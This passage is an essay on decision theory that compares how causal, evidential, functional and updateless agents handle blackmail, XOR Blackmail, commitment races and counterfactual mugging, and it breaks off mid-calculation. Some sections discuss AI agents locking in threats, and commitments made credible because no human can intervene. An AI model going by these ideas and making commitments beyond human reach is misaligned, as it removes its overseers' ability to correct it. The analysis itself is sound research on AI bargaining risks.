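Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, thinks its advice about blackmail is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. He argues that you might never have been threatened if you had been the kind of person who refuses, but you have been, and you can no longer avoid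 it.

Schwarz specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who would refuse could still be threatened. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz finds it insane to refuse, but he admits that this isn't much of an objection, since his opponents find it irrational to pay and neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

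One commenter on Schwarz's post replied that he had misjudged what FDT recommends, since an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. By the rule for p₀/p₁, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if refusers receive threats less than one millionth as often as payers. Few blackmailers could be that discriminating. But Schwarz needs only one possible case, and he answered that we can always imagine a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

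A blogger called omnizoid described a blackmailer who demands $1 and has a one in a googol chance (1 in 10¹⁰⁰) of threatening someone who wouldn't give in. Heighn defended refusing even in this case in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. If exposure is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a refuser's expected loss is $10⁻⁹⁴, while a payer is almost certain to lose $1. Heighn argues that the agent's decision is made twice, first in the blackmailer's head when he works out what the agent would do, and later in the agent's own head after the letter arrives. If the first decision is to refuse, the blackmailer almost certainly won't send the letter.

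Heighn also noticed that "one in a googol" is ambiguous. It could be the chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer, in which case refusing is the better policy. It could also mean that he threatens everyone, in a world where only one person in a googol would refuse. In that case an FDT agent pays, because refusing does nothing to prevent the threat. The share of victims who refuse can be tiny in both cases, so we can't use it to judge how much protection refusing offers. That depends on how often the blackmailer threatens refusers compared with payers.

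Schwarz's objection survives these corrections. One can think that a person holding the letter should pay and still agree that refusing is the more valuable policy, and even that it would be better to be a refuser. Schwarz points out that among people who have received a threat, payers lose only $1 while refusers are ruined, but that refusers usually do better once we also count how often each kind of person is threatened. He thinks that a decision theory should give good results across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, which favours comparing people who face the same choice.

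Schwarz asks what to do in the branch where a threat has arrived. Advocates of the argument from policy value also count the branches where none arrives, so they assume a different test and cannot use the argument to show that his is wrong. The same disagreement arises in counterfactual mugging, where half of all payers lose $100. With a blackmailer whose error rate is 0.0009, only nine in every 10,000 refusers receive a letter, but each of them loses $1,000,000. Almost everyone who follows the better policy of refusing is therefore glad of it, but the few who receive a letter have a much stronger reason to abandon it than the payers who lose $100 have to abandon theirs.

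Schwarz allows that a rational person might sometimes do what the better policy requires. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* he accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that ideally rational agents could bind themselves in advance. Someone who had bound themselves to take one box would do so, but they would be carrying out an earlier plan rather than making a decision. On this view, a victim who had bound themselves to refuse blackmail would also refuse without deciding to, while one who had not would still have to decide, and should pay.

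Schwarz also doubts that people should bind themselves in case they one day meet a predictor. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people she thinks would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, so someone who would take one box in the original leaves with $1,000, while someone who would take both leaves with $1,001,000. He argues that we can't say which disposition is more profitable until we know which demon we are more likely to meet.

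One could invent a similar benefactor who gives money to people who would submit to blackmail. An agent that thought such a benefactor likely enough would have reason to be a payer, just as an agent that expected No-mega would have reason to refuse Omega. But blackmailers have an obvious motive to seek out people who will pay, and it is hard to see why anyone would reward people for being easy to blackmail. A reader of Schwarz's post made a similar point about Newcomb's problem, saying that people often reward others they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare.

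Schwarz suggests that changing what the victim wants can also deter blackmailers. In his example, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and exposing him would hurt her as well. If Donald is proud enough to prefer bringing them both down to giving in, CDT tells him to refuse. Stormy can predict this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cared about others, and he notes that agents with a vengeful streak rarely face blackmail either.

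In Mechanical Blackmail, Donald's pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him for him to refuse. That pride would protect him from a blackmailer who could recognise it, but he would also refuse blackmailers who couldn't. An FDT agent adjusts its policy to the blackmailer. If the blackmailer always threatens payers and mistakes 0.11% of refusers for payers, the FDT agent pays and loses $1,000, while Donald refuses and loses $1,100 on average.

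## A blackmailer who threatens payers and refusers alike

Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail stops choosing her victims. She still writes the program and still asks for $1,000, but she now starts it for everyone whose secrets she holds, including people she expects to refuse. Payers and refusers are equally likely to get a letter, so p₀/p₁ is 1 and paying is the better policy. For someone who is certain to get a letter, the two policies are worth:

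- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −$1,000,000

If she reached only one person in ten, the figures would be −$100 and −$100,000, and paying would still be a thousand times cheaper.

CDT and EDT agents pay this blackmailer, as they paid the selective one. An FDT agent now pays too, because the letter would come even if it refused. An updateless agent also pays, because it makes the same comparison between paying and refusing, but from the viewpoint it had before the letter arrived.

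This blackmailer built the losing branch to make money, but her victim faces the same figures as a householder who can pay a plumber $1,000 to prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage. Some victims may hate that she profits, but that dislike is part of their payoffs, like Donald's pride. That someone else built a branch is not by itself a reason to refuse to pay in it.

The blackmailer's skill at prediction makes no difference if she ignores her predictions. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, but only because the predictor fills the opaque box according to her prediction. If she put the million in it for everyone, an FDT agent would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, however accurate her predictions were. Similarly, if a blackmailer knows for certain that someone will refuse but sends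 the letter anyway, refusing has not protected them.

Threatening everyone looks unprofitable for her. One refusal costs her as much as a thousand payments bring in, so she makes money only if fewer than one victim in 1,001 refuses. Unless she doesn't mind losing money, she must be counting on almost everyone to pay, so her decision does depend on how people in general respond, although no single victim can change it. An FDT agent might have reason to refuse if it thought that more than one in 1,001 of her potential victims reasoned exactly as it did, and that she would find this out before starting the program.

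She might also ignore her predictions on purpose, since a victim who cannot influence her has nothing to gain by refusing.

### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation* (Stuart Armstrong, 2010) sets out a model of blackmail by commitment that Armstrong credits to Yudkowsky. A stranger has learned of the Countess of Rectitude's affair with Baron Chastity. If he convincingly commits to exposing her unless she pays, she will pay, and he never has to expose anyone. The Baron could blackmail her in the same way, even though exposure would ruin him too. Armstrong has him threaten to burn down his own palace as well. As long as she is sure to pay, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threats would hurt him.

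In Armstrong's example, exposure costs the Baron and the Countess 100 units of utility each, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him. The Countess can only pay or refuse. The Baron chooses a tactic, which is a rule for how he will react to either choice. He considers four of them, and for each he works out what she would do if she knew he had adopted it:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
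|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10 | −10 |

He chooses blackmail. The Countess ends up 10 units below her outside option, and he gains what she loses.

The Baron has to act after the Countess so that he can react to her choice. But he must bind himself to his tactic before she decides, and she must believe that he has done so. She then treats his tactic as fixed, while he chooses it by working out how she would respond. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and two people cannot hold it over each other. The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, could protect her by promising to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her, provided the Archduke holds the same advantage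 over the Baron.

Armstrong notes that Omega also has this advantage in Newcomb's problem. The player takes Omega's rule for filling the boxes as given and can only choose how many to take. Omega uses its position to offer a million dollars, so we can't identify a blackmailer just by who sets the terms.

A commenter asked what would stop the Countess from committing beforehand never to respond to blackmail. If she did, and the Baron knew, he could get 0 by keeping quiet or −100 by exposing them both, so he would keep quiet. Another commenter concluded that whoever commits first wins. Once the Baron has bound himself, he will carry out his threat even if the Countess then commits to not responding.

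A third view in the thread was that nobody commits "first", because an agent's source code already settles what it will do, and the agent can only discover this and let others know. On this view, an agent that pays Omega in counterfactual mugging does so without having earlier decided to commit. The commenter who had defended the Countess answered that timing still matters in practice, because someone who learns of the other side's commitment before making their own will be tempted to treat the case as an exception.

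Armstrong also wrote the model as a pair of programs. The Baron's program inspects the Countess's source code and compares the four tactics only if she would accept his behaviour as fixed. He is therefore selective after all. He ignores any refusal once he has made his threat, but he first checks that the threat will work on her.

### Deciding to be unresponsive

The commenter who defended the Countess suggested a policy that takes this into account. Under it, the Countess should pay only blackmailers who would have threatened her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way.

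To see why the second condition matters, suppose a blackmailer can launch a machine that will demand $1,000 from an agent and do $10,000 of harm if the agent refuses. The machine makes no predictions, and she can't recall it once it is launched. Before launching it, she predicts whether the agent would pay, and she goes ahead only if she expects payment. She is right 95% of the time about payers and refusers alike.

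Judged after the launch, the policies are worth:

- Pay: −$1,000
- Refuse: −$10,000

Judged before her prediction, they are worth:

- Pay: 0.95 × (−$1,000) = −$950
- Refuse: 0.05 × (−$10,000) = −$500

Once launched, the machine threatens the agent whatever the agent's policy is, but the blackmailer was 19 times as likely to launch it against a payer as a refuser. The probability of the losing branch therefore still depends on the agent's policy, through the decision to launch. An FDT agent refuses the machine because that decision depended on a prediction of what the agent would do. A CDT agent that meets the machine pays, as the blackmailer hoped.

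Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes the same view. In the comments, Samin says that FDT and updateless agents would swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled into the road naturally, but not one that someone put there because they expected drivers to swerve.

The agent may not be able to tell which it is facing. Suppose that a fraction n of the blackmailers it might meet would have launched the machine whatever they predicted, and that the rest launch it only on a prediction of payment, with the same 95% accuracy. If all the machines look alike, the agent needs one policy for all of them:

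- Pay: −$1,000n − $950(1 − n)
- Refuse: −$10,000n − $500(1 − n)

Refusing is better only if n is below 1/21. If even one blackmailer in ten would have launched regardless, the agent should pay. Selective blackmailers then get paid too, because they look like the ones who threaten everyone, so they have an incentive to pretend they never made a prediction.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argued that such a disguise would stop working once it became common. If most of the "rocks" that make unfair demands turned out to be former calculating bargainers, people would start to suspect every rock. In the example, they would believe that n was small and begin to refuse. The commenter added that a refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can no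 longer decide anything.

Samin would also refuse a blackmailer who made herself unresponsive because she expected agents in general to give in, even if she never considered agents of this kind. The rule for p₀/p₁ supports refusing only if her expectation about agents in general was partly about agents like this one. Otherwise the agent is in the same position as a dentist whose blackmailer threatens all dentists, and paying is the better policy.

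### The race to commit

The Baron gains if he commits before the Countess does, and she avoids a loss if she commits before him. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who judge acts only by their consequences can be drawn into a race to commit as early as possible. Such agents don't care how their present options came about. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any threat they believe, unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

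Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order in which agents learn about each other while making choices, not to clock time. An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of another agent's commitment before making its own, even if the other agent made that commitment years later.

Suppose the Baron and the Countess must each decide without knowing whether the other has committed. If the Baron binds himself, he gains 10 if she has not already committed to refuse and loses 100 if she has, so binding himself is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that she has is below 1 in 11. If the Countess does nothing, she expects to pay him 10. If she commits, she loses 100 if he has already committed and nothing otherwise, so committing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he has is below 1 in 10. If each is confident enough that the other has not yet committed, both commit and both lose 100.

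Kokotajlo is most concerned about artificial agents that can alter their own code. Two of them might each commit to punishing bullies severely but define bullying differently. One might object to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which shares the gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for. By the time they met, neither could back down. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make this mistake, because they are under pressure to commit before they have thought it through. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself at the time.

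*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people may have an incentive to hand decisions to AI agents, because some commitments are credible only if no human can step in. It also notes that the ability to commit usually benefits an agent that uses it carefully.

The 2025 post about superintelligence originally argued that agents are under no such time pressure. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other side's commitment. In the post's example, two agents each decide what share of a pie to claim, and each destroys part of the other's share if the claims overlap. Under the post's penalties, if both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%, so a small misjudgement does limited damage.

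Four days later, the post carried a warning that this argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent seems to do better by making an exception for rocks that committed without foreseeing the exception, since this doesn't encourage any more of them. But if agents make that exception, becoming a rock without thinking about how others will respond wins, and the race may start again. A possible answer is that even simple minds can foresee some of a more complex agent's decisions, because those decisions may be built out of simpler reasoning that they share. The post's argument had assumed that agents could easily avoid being influenced in this way.

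Samin proposes giving in to threats some of the time, an idea taken from Yudkowsky's fiction. In the Ultimatum game, one player offers a split of $10, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Someone who thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4 accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The player making the offer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to offer $5.

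The Countess could use the same method and pay the Baron with 90% probability. He would then average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so he would do better to keep quiet. If he threatened her anyway, she would lose 19 on average, much less than the 100 she would lose by always refusing. But if the Baron would threaten her whatever her policy was, paying every time would be better still, since she would lose only 10.

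Her policy can deter the Baron only if he expects it before he binds himself. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could promise to back down if their demands clashed, but each might fear that the other would exploit this by asking for more. When Samin suggested that the probabilistic strategy would solve the problem, Anthony DiGiovanni replied that an agent might make a threat because it expected its target to have some other policy, and discovering the mistake afterwards would not undo the threat.

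The agenda itself proposes making such clashes less destructive through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, if incompatible demands would lead one AI to set off a doomsday device, both might agree in advance to fight without it. They could do so without first settling what a fair split would be or who should give way.

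### Which stage to judge from

In the example of the machine, the agent should pay if we judge its policy after the launch and refuse if we judge it before the blackmailer's prediction. Going back to the earlier stage may not be enough, because a blackmailer can add another. If she learns that agents refuse to pay when a machine was launched on a prediction, she can bind herself to launch machines without predicting anything, and she will if she expects agents to pay in that case. If her expectation was accurate enough, refusing is again the better policy when we judge it from before she bound herself.

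Decision theories also differ in how far back an agent can go when judging its policy. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in Retro Blackmail, a CDT agent finds no reason to refuse at any moment from its creation onwards. One can argue causally for refusing only by judging the policy from a time before the agent existed.

An agent might also have committed before it had thought of every possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it and reconsider its plan using the revised prior. This would help an agent that had never thought of deliberately unresponsive blackmailers, but the agent would still need some way to choose which stage its prior belongs to.

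It also doesn't help if both sides judge their policies from as early as they can. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updateless agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. The Countess can adopt a policy of refusing everyone who made himself unresponsive in order to be paid. But she made herself unresponsive too, because she expected the Baron to back down, and he can adopt a policy of ignoring anyone who did that. A commenter on Samin's post raised this symmetry as an objection, adding that some considerations, such as cooperation among targets, might break it in the targets' favour, but that others might favour those who make threats.

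The Countess asks only for her outside option, while the Baron wants to push her below it. That could be a reason to side with her and treat their commitments differently, but it doesn't follow from the formula for a policy's value, which the Baron can apply as well as she can.

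## A loss nobody caused and a letter written to exploit it

In XOR Blackmail, nobody causes the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour, but doesn't know, that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty learns whether it does, and predicts what she would do if he wrote to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two things being true. He explains his rule in the letter but doesn't say which of the two is true.

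With a perfect predictor, there are four combinations:

| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is p, the two policies are worth:

- Pay: −$1,000,000p − $1,000(1 − p)
- Refuse: −$1,000,000p

Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − p). Termites cost a payer and a refuser the same amount, but a payer also hands over $1,000 whenever her house is sound.

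The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, which has larger stakes. The agent and the researcher are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but there is no virus. The agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher knows whether there is a scandal and asks for $100 million under the same rule.

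- Pay: 0.996 × (−$100 million) + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.996 × $0 + 0.004 × (−$150 million) = −$0.6 million

An agent that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million, the same as it would without the researcher. An agent that pays expects to lose $99.6 million more, because it pays in the 996 cases out of 1,000 where there is no scandal.

### Why EDT pays and the others refuse

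An EDT agent who has received the termite letter conditions on each act:

- E[U | pay, letter] = −$1,000
- E[U | refuse, letter] = −$1,000,000

It pays. The figures are the same as in Mechanical Blackmail, where the payment stopped the program that would have done the harm, but here the payment stops nothing. Paying looks better only because someone who gets a letter and pays must have a sound house.

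A CDT agent asks what paying would cause. If q is the probability it gives to termites after reading the letter, it compares:

- E[U | do(pay), letter] = −$1,000,000q − $1,000
- E[U | do(refuse), letter] = −$1,000,000q

Paying costs $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent refuses. If it knows it will refuse, it can work out from the letter that its house has termites, but it still has no reason to pay.

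An FDT agent refuses to pay because when the predictor sends letters depends on how the agent's decision procedure responds to them, but the chance of termites does not. The agent therefore compares the policies of paying and refusing from the standpoint before any letter arrives, and refusing costs less.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask a refuser with termites what would have happened if she had paid. If she follows CDT, she answers that the letter would still have come, the house would still have termites and she would be another $1,000 poorer, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. The house has termites on either answer, so the disagreement doesn't matter here, although it did in Mechanical Blackmail.

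In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous correspondent suggested to Soares that never paying may be the best strategy at the outset, but that once you know you will get a letter, the best strategy is to pay. Soares replied that paying wastes $1,000 even then. The homeowner's policy determines whether a perfect predictor sends letters only to houses with termites or only to houses without them, but it doesn't change how likely her house is to have termites. By paying, she spends $1,000 to ensure that she would get a letter only if her house had no termites.

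The correspondent also suspected that the puzzle depended on perfect prediction. Soares answered that a predictor who is right 99% of the time would be enough, and perhaps even 51% if termites cost enough more than the demand. Suppose the house has a 50% chance of having termites, and the predictor is right 51% of the time. Someone who receives the letter then has a 49% chance of termites if she pays and a 51% chance if she refuses. An EDT agent expects to lose $491,000 if she pays and $510,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

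Refusing is still the better policy at that accuracy and at any other. A refuser who gets a termite letter by mistake can throw it away, unlike a refuser in Mechanical Blackmail.

### An exogenous loss is not a reason to pay

The homeowner's choice doesn't affect the chance of termites, just as the agent's choice doesn't affect the chance of tails in counterfactual mugging. But an agent that pays Omega on tails gains on heads, while the homeowner's payment doesn't improve either branch. If there are termites, a payer and a refuser both lose $1,000,000. If there are none, the payer loses $1,000 and the refuser loses nothing.

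We therefore can't decide whether to pay by asking whether a person or nature caused the loss. It makes sense to pay the blackmailer who threatens everyone, even though she created the harm herself, but not to pay the predictor, who had nothing to do with the termites.

In Evidential Blackmail, refusing is the better policy because it saves the homeowner the payment, whether or not it also makes a letter less likely. A refuser has a 0.4% chance of hearing from the researcher and a payer has a 99.6% chance, so her refusal may look like the kind that deters blackmailers. But if the termite rumour were 90% likely to be true, a refuser would get a letter 90% of the time and a payer only 10% of the time, and refusing would still be better by $100 on average.

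In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail. In his version of the letter, the predictor says that he didn't put the termites there. Yudkowsky points out that the predictor can write to every EDT agent in town who has $1,000 to spare, after checking that the house has no termites, because each of them will make the letter true by paying. The predictor can't honestly write to someone who would refuse to pay and whose house has no termites, because her refusal would make the letter false.

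The predictor might still write to a few refusers with termites, to make himself more credible to everyone else. Yudkowsky notes that they would be getting a valuable warning for free. If treating termites early saves $50,000, 1% of houses have them, and the predictor writes to every refuser with termites, then a refuser is on average $500 better off than if the predictor had never existed. Someone who refuses blackmail can at best do as well as their outside option, but a refuser here can do better.

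### Can an evidential decision theorist refuse?

The more elaborate versions of EDT that recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem don't help the homeowner. One uses Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who notices her urge to smoke has already learned what smoking would tell her about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But the predictor's rule depends on what the homeowner does, not on an urge she could notice first. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the homeowner pays even with perfect self-knowledge.

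Another version, called ratification, has the agent check whether an act still looks best once she expects to do it. A homeowner who is almost sure that she will pay is also almost sure that her house is sound. She still pays, because refusing would be evidence of termites.

The exception is an agent who assigns zero probability to paying. She refuses because she can't condition on an act she thinks is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a poor solution because someone else has to identify the right act and convince the agent that she will choose it.

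An EDT agent's beliefs about itself can also do harm when there is no predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who believes she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had interfered with her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she follows EDT, she takes the $1, which fits her belief. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 and proves the belief wrong.

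Updateless EDT is a more promising reply. An agent that chooses its policy before any letter arrives assigns the same probability to termites whether it plans to pay or refuse, so it refuses. It also pays Omega and refuses the selective blackmailer. XOR Blackmail therefore counts against an EDT agent that updates on the letter, but not against every agent that treats its own acts as evidence.

Being updateless helps only if the agent's policy isn't evidence about termites. Suppose cautious people tend both to pay when asked and to have their timber treated, so 0.5% of payers have termites and 1% of refusers do. An updateless EDT agent that knew only this would expect to lose $5,995 as a payer and $10,000 as a refuser, so it would pay. This is the smoking lesion problem again, and here the tickle defence does help, because once the agent knows how cautious it is, choosing to pay gives it no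 further evidence about termites.

Someone could also defend ordinary EDT by accepting that it pays. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a blog post mainly about bets made by people who are unsure of their place in the world, argues that an EDT agent should commit to a policy in advance if it can. If it didn't commit, it should act on its current beliefs and has no reason to choose as if it were still at an earlier stage. According to the post, an agent facing counterfactual mugging should therefore commit to paying if it can do so beforehand, but refuse if it is "born into" the problem.

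By the same reasoning, a homeowner who knew about the predictor in advance should commit to refusing, and one who first learns of him from the letter should pay. Paying the blackmailer is harder to defend than refusing Omega. An agent that refuses Omega after tails keeps $100 in the actual world, but with a perfect predictor, every homeowner who pays has a sound house and so wastes her money.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that an agent's reasoning becomes "more updateless" if the agent might be the predictor's simulation. This possibility gave a CDT agent a reason to pay Omega, and it could also change what EDT recommends.

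Suppose the predictor runs one copy of the homeowner and shows the copy a letter whether or not there are termites. A homeowner reading a letter could be the copy, and people disagree about what she should infer from it. On one view, she should rule out only possibilities in which nobody reads a letter. The copy always reads one, so the homeowner learns nothing about termites and refuses to pay.

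On another view, she should also favour possibilities in which more versions of her read a letter. If the chance of termites was 1% to begin with, it is now about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. She expects to lose about $6,000 by paying and $19,800 by refusing, so she still pays. But with the figures from Evidential Blackmail, the agent expects to lose about $100.1 million by paying and $1.2 million by refusing, so it refuses on either view.

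### Does EDT manage the news?

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, with Newcomb's problem in mind, accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news" and of commending the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example. FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box, though not because doing so would be good news.

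Earlier attempts to find a better example drew objections. Frank Arntzenius described a predictor who forecasts whether an agent will win its bets, so that EDT agents tend to lose money over time. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price objected that this was a strange thing to predict and that the argument applied only in the long run. Ian Wells constructed a case in which an EDT agent is certain to end up poorer than a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein replied that the two agents have different expectations about what they will do, so they don't face the same decision problem.

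An evidentialist could say something similar about XOR Blackmail. Among people who receive the letter, payers have sound houses and lose $1,000, while refusers have termites and lose $1,000,000. The evidentialist can therefore ask the refusers what one-boxers ask in Newcomb's problem: "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" A causal decision theorist would compare payers and refusers whose houses are in the same condition, whether or not they received a letter. Refusers then lose $1,000 less than payers if the house is sound and the same amount if it has termites.

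Isaacs and Levinstein count XOR Blackmail as evidence for Lewis's charge, but they prefer a case of their own, which needs no unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds, and in each round a light flashes green or red. The light is 90% likely to be green after heads and 90% likely to be red after tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each decision, and he is certain that he always decides the same way. He now sees a red light.

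If John is someone who doesn't pay, he should put his chance of torture at 90%. If he does pay, he may have rigged the light he is looking at, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out in full, paying lowers his estimate to about 86.7%. An EDT agent who minds torture much more than losing a dollar therefore pays. CDT and FDT agents keep the dollar because paying can't change how the coin landed.

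The full version uses a second coin to make one round's light bright and the other's dim. Without this difference, if John ruled out only the possibilities in which he never sees red, he would give torture the same probability whether or not he paid, and EDT would tell him to keep the dollar. With it, no two flashes look alike, so EDT no longer gives that advice. The tickle defence doesn't help John either. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring ratification probably would, but they reject the requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act.

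In John's case, an evidentialist can't use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against people who keep their money, because the kidnappers torture payers just as often. Payers just see more red lights, so each red light is a weaker sign of torture.

Ahmed has defended EDT by distinguishing several meanings of "ostrich-like". He would reserve the term for theories that recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend this. But they say their objection doesn't depend on the definition, because John is still paying for better news about a coin that has already landed.

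## Counterfactual muggings designed to take the payer's money

The greedy predictor in XOR Blackmail makes his money from EDT agents and gets nothing from an updateless agent. But an updateless agent does pay Omega, because it gives weight to a prize it already knows it won't receive. Someone who wanted that agent's money could therefore copy Nesov's game and change the terms. She would ask for $100 after tails, as Omega does, and tell the same story about heads.

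The original game is worth an average of $4,950 to a payer only because the coin was fair and Omega would have paid $10,000 on heads, a hundred times the $100 it asks for on tails. A designer can tamper with the coin, the promise or the stakes to take the payer's money.

### A coin that rarely lands heads

Let h be the probability of heads. If the prediction is perfect, the two policies are worth:

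- Pay: h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100
- Refuse: $0

Paying is better when h, the probability of heads, is above 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. A payer gains an average of $1 a game if h is 1%, and loses an average of $49.50 if h is 0.5%. So the agent should pay even if it thinks tails was fifty times as likely as heads.

When the prize is smaller relative to the price, it takes less bias toward tails to make paying a losing policy. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on how adversaries could exploit the way advanced AI systems make decisions, describes the game with a price of $1 and a prize of $10. Paying is then worthwhile only if heads had a probability above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

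An updateless agent decides using the probabilities it held before it heard the result. Suppose half the people who run this game use a fair coin and half use a coin with two tails. Someone who has just heard "tails" should think it twice as likely that the coin has two tails, because that coin always leads to a request and a fair one does so only half the time. An updateless agent still gives the two coins even odds, so it values paying at 0.5 × $4,950 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,425. It would refuse only if it initially thought that more than 98% of the coins had two tails.

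Which probability the agent should use is less clear when its estimate has changed over the years. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble, where red corresponds to heads. The agent stands to win or lose the same amount, 1,000 units of utility, so paying is the better policy only if red was more likely than blue. But the agent's estimate has gone up and down during its long study of the urn, and Omega also shows it a chart of prices from a prediction market on the question. The post's question is which of these probabilities belongs in the calculation. Almost any of them would give the same answer with Nesov's stakes, but with equal stakes a designer could profit from an agent that relied on an old estimate that put the chance of red too high.

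*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers part of an answer. In one of its examples, the agent can look at a clue before a mugging with a $2 prize and a $1 price. The clue is right 75% of the time. If it is equally likely to point to heads or tails, the policies are worth:

- Always pay: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Pay only if the clue points to heads: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

The agent should therefore look at the clue and use it, provided Omega keeps the clue the same when it works out what the agent would have done after tails. If Omega imagines a different clue to match the different result, the agent does better to choose a policy before looking. For the urn, this suggests using the agent's last estimate before it learned the marble's colour, as long as Omega keeps the agent's earlier evidence the same when it imagines the other marble.

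### A request that comes only after tails

The designer can take the payer's money even with a fair coin. She tosses it until it lands tails, then finds someone, tells them about the toss, says that she would have paid them $10,000 on heads, and asks for $100. She never approaches anyone after heads, so a payer loses $100 every time, just as they would with a two-tailed coin.

Omega and the designer both ask for money only after tails, but after heads Omega gives payers $10,000 and the designer gives them nothing. Someone who hears the request can't tell from the coin which one is asking. They have to believe that whoever is asking had settled on the game, including the prize, without regard to how the coin landed.

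The decision to offer the bet doesn't have to come before the toss. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one person pointed out that Omega might know the result all along. It could even say that it will toss the coin a thousand years from now and has foreseen tails. The calculation only requires that the agent not know how the coin would land. Another commenter replied that Omega must then have decided to offer the bet without using its advance knowledge. A designer who foresees the tosses and offers the bet only on tails can take just as much of the payer's money as one who waits for each coin to land.

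She may not even have to lie about the terms. After a coin has landed tails, she could sign a binding promise to pay $10,000 if that same coin turned out to have landed heads. The promise would be sincere but never cost her anything. An agent that checks only whether she keeps her promises would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the agent starts out thinking that there is a probability s that such a game comes from someone who would really have paid on heads, and that otherwise it comes from someone who plays only on tails. Paying is then worth

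s × $4,950 − (1 − s) × $100

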